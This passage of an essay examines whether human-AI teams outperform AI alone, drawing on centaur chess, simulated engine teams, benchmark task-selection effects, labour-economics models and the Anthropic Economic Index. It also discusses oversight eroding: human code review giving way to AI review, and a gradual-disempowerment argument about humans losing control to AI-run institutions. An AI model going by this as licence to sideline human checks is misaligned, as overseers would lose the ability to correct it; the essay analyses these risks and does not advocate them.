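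The crossover also depended on how long the players had to think. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase) describes a poll in which many players wanted longer games, mainly because these might give people a better chance to contribute. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen summarises a debate among computer-chess enthusiasts. Around 2008, the best teams were better than engines alone at 90 minutes a game. By 2013, some enthusiasts thought that people no longer added anything at that speed but still did in correspondence chess, where players might have a day for each move. In games lasting a minute or less, people couldn't help at all.

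Even a game with unchanging rules had no single crossover date. A person needs time to find an engine's mistake, and probably needs more as the engine improves. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, won two games and drew a third against Hydra in a 2005 match that lasted many months.

According to *Cyborg evals*, teams of a person and a computer were clearly better than chess engines from 2005 to 2007, and whether they were better was disputed from 2010 to 2017. It dates the end of any advantage to 2017, when AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, appeared. The essay doesn't support these dates with game results. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best team came third, but the team may have used a weaker engine or slower hardware. Kasparov said that year that he was still confident the right person with a computer could beat the best computer.

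Estimates of how long the teams' advantage lasted range from about three years to more than twelve. Narrowing that range would have required testing the same engine on the same hardware with and without a person, over many games and at several time limits. The freestyle tournaments could not provide this comparison because their main attraction was that they allowed almost anything.

Correspondence chess probably gives people their best remaining chance to contribute, but a debate from 2013 can't show whether they still do against today's engines. Game results may not show it either. If both sides have an engine strong enough to avoid losing, a person who finds a slightly better move may still only get a draw, so the score, like a saturated benchmark, wouldn't reflect the improvement.

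### Simulated chess teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein made a more controlled comparison by using programs for both members of a team. Maia imitates human players, in this case strong amateurs, while Leela learned by playing against itself. When they recommended different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish. The table shows the share of points won when Maia and Leela were about equally strong, with a draw counted as half a point.

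| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by an expert engine, shallow search | 48% |
| Team managed by an expert engine, best result | 50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on game outcomes | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

The expert engine would have scored 94% by playing its own moves with its deepest search, but that search helped the team hardly more than a shallow one. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this was because the engine evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. The trained network did better, even though it saw only the position and not the two recommended moves. It had learned which player to follow in which positions, much as Cramton and Stephen had learned the weaknesses of their engines.

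The oracle simulated how the game would continue after each move against that particular opponent. No real manager could do this, so its score indicates how well a manager might do by always choosing perfectly between the two players.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Teams managed by the expert or the trained network still outperformed the first of these playing alone, but not the two strongest. The oracle's results showed that considerable gains remained possible because Maia still sometimes had the better move, but neither the expert nor the network could tell when.

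This supports the argument that AI will outperform the teams in practice, though it casts doubt on the idea that a weaker partner has nothing left to offer. But Maia only suggests moves, whereas a human player can also prepare openings or decide which engine to consult. The oracle's gain may also overstate what Maia offered, since part of it could come from having two moves to test against a known opponent, and a second engine might have supplied an equally useful alternative.

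### How far chess resembles work

Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and both players can see everything on the board, which Kasparov calls "100 percent information". An engine can also practice by playing millions of games against itself. An AI that helps a lawyer can't practice on millions of real cases, and the lawyer's client may not have decided what counts as winning.

*Gwern about centaurs*, a discussion of comments by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, summarises his view that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. A reader objects that chess, a game with limited options and full information, is a poor guide to human activity as a whole. Gwern replies that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when they liked the lesson.

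That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection. If chess was too unlike ordinary work to be evidence that partnerships would last, its later history isn't evidence that they will fail elsewhere. At most, it disproves the claim that skilled people will always find a way to improve on a stronger machine.

Hidden information doesn't preserve people's contribution to a team unless they have it and the AI doesn't. Kasparov contrasts chess with poker, where players can't see each other's cards, but he noted in 2010 that programs were getting better at poker too. A person advising a poker program couldn't see the opponent's cards either. A lawyer who has spoken to a client privately is in a much better position, because the lawyer may know things the AI doesn't.

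In other ways, people have more advantages in chess than at work. The freestyle players were enthusiasts who had studied their engines closely, and the score didn't account for wages. An ordinary employee may know much less about where an AI tends to fail, and the employer has to pay for the time spent checking it. So although work gives people more opportunities to contribute, some jobs could reach the crossover at a smaller gap in ability between people and AI than chess did.

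### How much people still do in AI research

AI research resembles ordinary work more than chess does, because researchers must decide what to investigate and whether the answer is good. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

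This suggests that people still contributed a great deal, since the agents would presumably have done worse on those tasks without them. But the figure only covers tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out any that a person's intervention ruined. To measure the human contribution, OpenAI would have to rerun the same tasks without human intervention. The figure also means that close to half of the successful tasks needed no intervention.

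In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, but the growth is very fast even if those ratings are generous. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led.

Leading a project is also different from doing it well without help. Claude could lead a project that would have failed if a researcher hadn't corrected one mistake, and a researcher could lead one while only slowing Claude down. The growth in the share that Claude leads therefore shows that people are handing over more of the work, but not how close the crossover is. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest that it may be much closer for some parts of research than for others, since the agents did the engineering easily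 but reached poor conclusions.

### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Whether evaluations eventually show AI alone outperforming human-AI teams depends largely on which tasks researchers choose. They can keep the same tasks every year, replace them with ones that the latest AI fails, or draw a new sample from real work.

| Tasks | Year | AI alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
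| Same tasks every year | 1 | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| Same tasks every year | 2 | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Same tasks every year | 3 | 95 | 93 | −2 |
| New tasks that the latest AI fails | 1 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| New tasks that the latest AI fails | 2 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| New tasks that the latest AI fails | 3 | 0 | 20 | +20 |

If the tasks stay the same and AI keeps improving, the results increasingly favor AI alone over human-AI teams. Chess is an extreme case, because its rules stayed the same while engines improved for decades. Keeping the tasks fixed is the fairest way to test whether AI alone has overtaken the teams on those tasks, but it doesn't cover new kinds of work that people may have started doing in the meantime.

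If a researcher includes only tasks that the AI fails, the human contribution can't be negative, because the AI scores zero and the team can't score lower. Luo and colleagues' rule for accepting templates in CentaurEval comes close to this, as does the advice in *Cyborg evals* on choosing tasks. A benchmark that kept replacing its tasks this way could still show a human contribution long after the AI had taken over most of the work.

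A simple partial remedy is to publish how many tasks the researcher had to reject. Suppose the AI fails 60 of every 100 candidate tasks in the first year but only five in the third. The team's score on the tasks that were kept could be the same in both years, but the share of candidate tasks on which people can be shown to help would have fallen from 60% to 5%.

Whether a sample of real work shows a human contribution can depend on which jobs are in it. If a company does the same jobs in the third year as in the first, the human contribution will be −2, as in the table. But if half of its jobs are now harder ones, on which the AI scores 40 and the team scores 65, the average human contribution is (−2 + 25)/2, or +11.5. People would still be useful overall, even though they no longer helped with any of the work the company did in the first year.

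Even a sample of real work can be misleading if it includes only jobs that people still get paid for. Yi and colleagues drew their tasks from Upwork, which is much closer to real demand than a set of puzzles. But a client who gets a satisfactory logo from a chatbot never posts the job. If this happens often, the jobs left on Upwork will increasingly be ones that AI does badly, and the sample will resemble a benchmark that excludes everything AI can do. To avoid this, researchers would have to sample all the work clients want done, including work they no longer pay anyone to do.

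### Replies to the argument

Supporters of team evaluation can reply that people have had little practice working with AI, especially in experiments, which rarely gave them the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. Cramton and Stephen show how much practice can achieve. But the players who later lost their advantage over engines had also practised a lot, so training may only delay the point at which AI outperforms the teams. Training could still prevent losses by teaching people when to leave the AI's answer unchanged.

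Poor results may also come from badly designed collaboration. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats deliberately designed collaboration as the exception to the losses that usually occur when the AI is stronger than the human. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person only "ceremonially" in the loop.

Kulveit and colleagues cite some examples of better design. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that AI agents designed to cooperate with people achieved far higher team scores than agents trained only by playing with copies of themselves. Woelfle and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together assessed systematic reviews (structured summaries of research) with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. These results show that the average team in an experiment may perform well below what is possible. But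 they don't show that good design will keep working as the gap in ability widens, and in the chess simulations even the trained manager eventually stopped helping.

A more general reply is that finding a crossover is useful. A hospital should want to know if its doctors have begun to make an AI's diagnoses worse. *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing the AI alone with the team for each new model, which could help forecast when AI will be able to do a kind of work without people. It warns that this only works if the test isn't saturated and covers all the relevant work.

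The strength of this reply depends on why someone supports team evaluation. If the aim is to predict how well AI will work in practice, an evaluation succeeds when it accurately shows that the person no longer helps. But that result also gives employers a reason to replace people, which is a problem if the aim is to steer developers away from replacing them.

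## What could keep people useful after AI is better at the task

A person can have a role in work without improving its result. A patient adds nothing to a surgeon's accuracy, but the surgeon still needs the patient's consent to operate. A manager who signs every report without reading it also has a role but contributes nothing. The human contribution, T − A, measures only how much a person raises the score above the AI's on a given task. It can fall to zero while people still choose the tasks, answer for the results, or do jobs that would otherwise use up scarce computing power.

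People's roles might last for at least five reasons: their goals, responsibility, checking, bottlenecks and comparative advantage. Some of these reasons would still hold if AI became much better, and a team evaluation would miss several of them.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index measures

The best-known statistic on whether people still take part in AI's work comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses software to sort conversations with Claude into five types. Three count as augmentation: the person learns something, improves a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, or asks Claude to check their work. The other two count as automation: the person hands over a task and either leaves it to Claude or sends back corrections.

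| Month of data | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | |

The figures up to November come from Anthropic's January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), and the February figure comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. By these figures, the 52% that Kulveit and colleagues cite was higher than the share in August 2025 but lower than the share in January 2025. Anthropic's June report, the latest, has no new overall share (Anthropic, 2026).

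These figures cover Claude's website and apps. Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of that business use as automation. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the automated share had fallen sharply by February.

The Index doesn't measure the human contribution, because it doesn't compare the results with what Claude would have produced alone. A writer who asks for ten revisions counts as augmentation even if the article ends up worse, while an engineer who saves a project with one well-chosen instruction counts as automation. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual also counts as automation, although only the sender knew that the email should be casual.

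### Goals

An AI may be better than any architect at drawing kitchens and still not know which kitchen a client wants. Suppose half of a builder's clients want storage and half want open space. If the AI gives everyone a storage-heavy design, the first half rate it 90 and the second half 50, an average of 70. If the clients first tell the AI what they want, the average is 90, so the human contribution is +20. An AI that draws better kitchens might get ratings of 100 and 60 without this information, an average of 80, and 100 from everyone with it, so the human contribution would still be +20.

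A test with a fixed answer key would hide this contribution, because whoever wrote the key has already decided what a good kitchen is, and the AI working alone gets the same brief as the team. To detect it, researchers would have to let each participant judge the result by their own wishes, and keep those wishes from the AI working alone. *Collaborative Gym* does something similar with its simulated users.

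This contribution can still shrink, because a person's knowledge of their own wishes is private information that an AI can acquire. If the AI guesses clients' tastes correctly nine times out of ten, perhaps from old emails, it averages 96 points without asking, and asking adds only four.

People may also not know what they want until they see a draft. In the June report, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Requests for blog posts were similar in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but the median session there had only one human prompt. The chat users may have been working out what they wanted to say, or most of those rounds may have been unnecessary. Nobody recorded which posts the users liked better.

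Better AI doesn't change whose wishes count. Even an AI that predicted a client's taste perfectly would be working to the client's standard. This is a good reason to think that people will keep some role, but only as customers, who pay for work instead of being paid for it. A company's owners may always have to say what they want from it, but most of its employees carry out somebody else's goals, so this reason does little to protect their jobs.

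### Responsibility

If a diagnosis is wrong, a court can fine the doctor and a professional body can take away her licence. Neither threat has much effect on an AI. A society might therefore require a human to make the decision even where the AI is more accurate.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, the Act doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision, so a single employee might oversee thousands of decisions.

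The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A legal duty doesn't lapse when AI improves, so this reason could outlast most of the others. But legislators can change the law, as the new dates show. If an AI were clearly more accurate than the people overseeing it, companies would have a strong argument for dropping the requirement.

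Where no law applies, people already disagree about whether to keep a human decision. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate among programmers, who traditionally check each other's code before it takes effect. Some think people must remain accountable at every step. Others think human review stops AI from delivering the promised gains. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review in its instructions to its AI agents.

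There is little evidence that a human overseer improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the human. In most experiments where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone.

However, these experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, and a law may have other aims. Suppose a hiring system starts rejecting every applicant from one town. An overseer who notices and switches it off could be worth having, even if her decisions about individual applicants are worse than the system's. To test this, researchers would have to give overseers a system that goes badly wrong and see whether they stop it.

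A team evaluation can show whether a person required by law helps the team, but not whether the law should require one, because a score doesn't include the value of having somebody to hold responsible.

### Checking

Someone who doesn't trust an AI may want a person to check its work, even if the AI usually does better than people. The checker is a kind of insurance. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 payments a year and gets one of them so wrong that it costs $1 million. A checker who costs $20 per payment and has an even chance of catching the mistake costs $200,000 a year and saves $500,000 on average. But a team evaluation with 200 randomly chosen payments has only a 2% chance of including the bad one, so the checker would probably look like a waste of money.

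Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but people will also give it bigger jobs, so each mistake may do more harm. The need for human checkers could therefore grow or shrink, while their ability to check the work is more likely to shrink. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, but checking a long proof can take an expert weeks, and there may be no quick way to tell whether a plan for reorganising a company is sound. If an AI's work becomes too hard for any available expert to follow, people may still want a human check but be unable to get a useful one.

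The volume of AI output is also a problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. If that output doubled twice, each week's output would take two working weeks to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how one software company handled a similar problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests (sets of program changes submitted for review) within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

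The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

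The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra load went into approvals without any comment.

This may not have done much harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that gradually becomes hard to maintain. The reviews that disappeared may have been catching very little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems. To find out, a company would have to assign some changes to human review at random.

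Using an AI to check another AI removes much of the load, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust the checker.

### Bottlenecks

When a job has several steps, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole job. If AI writes code in seconds but a person still has to decide whether to release it, the number of programs released depends mostly on how fast that person decides.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this effect in data on more than 100,000 GitHub users. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work by themselves.

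| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. App marketplaces showed a similar gap. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

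The study was not randomized, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy project. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. If each release now contains more improvements, users may have gained more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, which builds on earlier work by economists Michael Kremer and Charles Jones. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a hundred extra left shoes don't make up for one missing right shoe. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

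In a simplified version with two equally important steps, final output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the step that AI does and L is the human effort in the other step. Both start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles X, final output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies X by ten, output rises by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of X would add hardly anything more.

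People also become more valuable in this model. At the start, 10% more human effort raises output by less than 5%, but once X is practically unlimited, the same increase raises output by 10%. A person at a bottleneck could therefore become more important as AI improves at everything else.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that waiting probably happens only because the person is away, but Wilmers and colleagues also conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

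A bottleneck protects people only while AI can't do the step or isn't allowed to. The 0.25 describes how people made software up to 2026 and could change as AI takes over more of the process. In the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers became a bottleneck, and within a year the company had routed much of the work around them. Employers also gain more from automating a bottleneck as it gets busier.

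Whether a team evaluation detects a bottleneck depends on where the task ends. A test that stops when the code passes its checks would miss any bottleneck after that point, because the AI has already done everything the test measures. A test that runs from a customer's request to a working release would show a large human contribution if the AI couldn't finish alone. Researchers should also report why the AI couldn't finish, because it would score zero whether it lacked the skill to release the program or the rules forbade it to.

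### Comparative advantage

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI. Suppose a computer chip running an AI can do 20 analyses or 10 reviews in an hour, while a person can do one analysis or two reviews.

| Worker | Analyses per hour | Reviews per hour | Analyses given up for each review |
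|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose an AI chip can do 20 analyses or 10 reviews an hour, while a person can do one analysis or two reviews. The chip is better at both jobs, but if she spends an hour on two reviews, she frees 12 minutes of its time, enough for four more analyses. If she spent the hour on analysis, she would add only one. She is therefore useful as a reviewer, even though the chip reviews five times as fast as she does.

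Her pay is another matter. If a chip-hour costs $5, the 0.2 hours she saves are worth $1, and no employer would pay more than that for an hour of her reviews. In general, the most her hour can be worth is

price of a chip-hour × (her output per hour / the chip's output per hour)

Better AI reduces the second part. Suppose a new chip can do 40 analyses or 100 reviews in an hour. The person's comparative advantage switches to analysis, because a review now takes the chip as long as 0.4 analyses. One analysis saves 0.025 chip-hours, so at the same price her hour is worth about 12 cents.

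Demand could raise the first part. If chips became so scarce that an hour on the original chip cost $100, her hour of reviews would be worth $20. Her wage would then depend on how quickly factories could make more chips, which she can't control.

People keep a comparative advantage in some tasks however much AI improves, as long as computing power is limited. But this argument leaves out the cost of working with people. If a person's work is worth $1 an hour to a company, and explaining the job, waiting for her and correcting her mistakes costs more than that, the company does better without her even if she works for nothing.

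A team evaluation that sets no limit on computing power would miss her usefulness, because the AI could do all the reviews and analyses itself. Researchers have to fix the computing budget to detect it, as in the Stanford lab's production function. Suppose the AI alone and the team each get one chip-hour and have to complete two reviews and as many analyses as possible. The AI alone completes 16 analyses and the team completes 20, so the human contribution is +4 analyses.

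The result changes if the team and the AI alone get the same budget instead of the same computing power. If the person earns $20 an hour, the team costs $25, which would buy the AI five chip-hours. The AI alone could then finish the reviews and 96 analyses, compared with the team's 20. Both tests are fair, and together they show that she helps when computing power is fixed but isn't worth hiring at $20 an hour.

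### New work or a smaller share

These examples assume a fixed list of jobs, but past technologies have added new ones. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation lets machines take over existing tasks, while innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. David Autor found that the spread of computers eliminated many routine jobs but increased demand for abstract work and services. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that wages and productivity growth can both suffer if too much innovation goes towards replacing people, so they don't claim that new work will always appear in time.

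AI has already created some new work. At Anthropic, "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI) rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and AI may learn to direct agents too.

In a later paper, from 2025, Restrepo studied what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work. As Demirer and colleagues note, he separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from accessory work, which it doesn't. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work and people may keep some of the accessory work. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, as with the $1 reviewer, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. This is compatible with his earlier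 work with Acemoglu because that theory assumes people have an advantage at some new tasks, and here he studies the case where they don't.

According to Demirer and colleagues' summary, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how automation and investment affect wages. Automation removes tasks from people, while investment in more machines can make the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on which happens faster.

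In a paper for The Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify three scenarios for the United States in 2030, which they stress are not forecasts. Their model assumes that when AI fully automates a task, the whole wage bill for it goes to the owners of capital. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026) reports that labour's share of income falls from 60% in two of the scenarios.

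| Result in 2030 | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, compared with no AI | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive work, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other work, compared with no AI | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Workers can receive a smaller share of a larger economy and still earn as much. If labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group would earn about 1% more in the substantial scenario than without AI, and about the same in the extreme one. Nearly all of the gain in the extreme scenario would go to the owners of capital. Among workers, office workers' wages would fall while pay for manual and interpersonal work rose by a third.

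The main disagreement is about whether people will always be able to do some valuable tasks more cheaply than AI. History supports those who expect new work, but no earlier technology could learn new tasks as generally as AI might. The models of a shrinking share only show what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

A team evaluation can test whether people help with a new job once the job exists, but it gives no information about how many such jobs there will be or what they will pay.

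### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose more than income if their work were no longer needed. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does those things instead, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

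The argument extends Brynjolfsson's worry in *The Turing Trap* about workers' bargaining power to voters, officials and audiences. People can lose that power even if no single step is a mistake. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages. The companies gain influence over the rules, which then make it easier to replace more people. By the time people object, they may have little left to withhold that companies or governments need.

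This weakens some of the other reasons to expect people's roles to last. If an AI serves people because their goals count, somebody has to make sure those goals continue to count. A law that requires a human decision depends on a government that still answers to voters. Such roles could still exist formally after people lost the power to enforce them.

One objection is that people have sources of power other than work. Retired people don't work, but they vote, own property and have legal rights, and many governments treat them generously. If everyone owned a share of the companies that run AI, they might keep both an income and some influence. A defender of the argument can reply that retired people live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against it,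 because nobody has seen how well votes and property rights hold up in a society that needs hardly anyone's work.

Team evaluations would give poor warning that people were losing bargaining power. In each job, a test might correctly show that the AI does better alone, and the employer might sensibly act on the result. No individual test would measure the combined effect of thousands of employers doing this.
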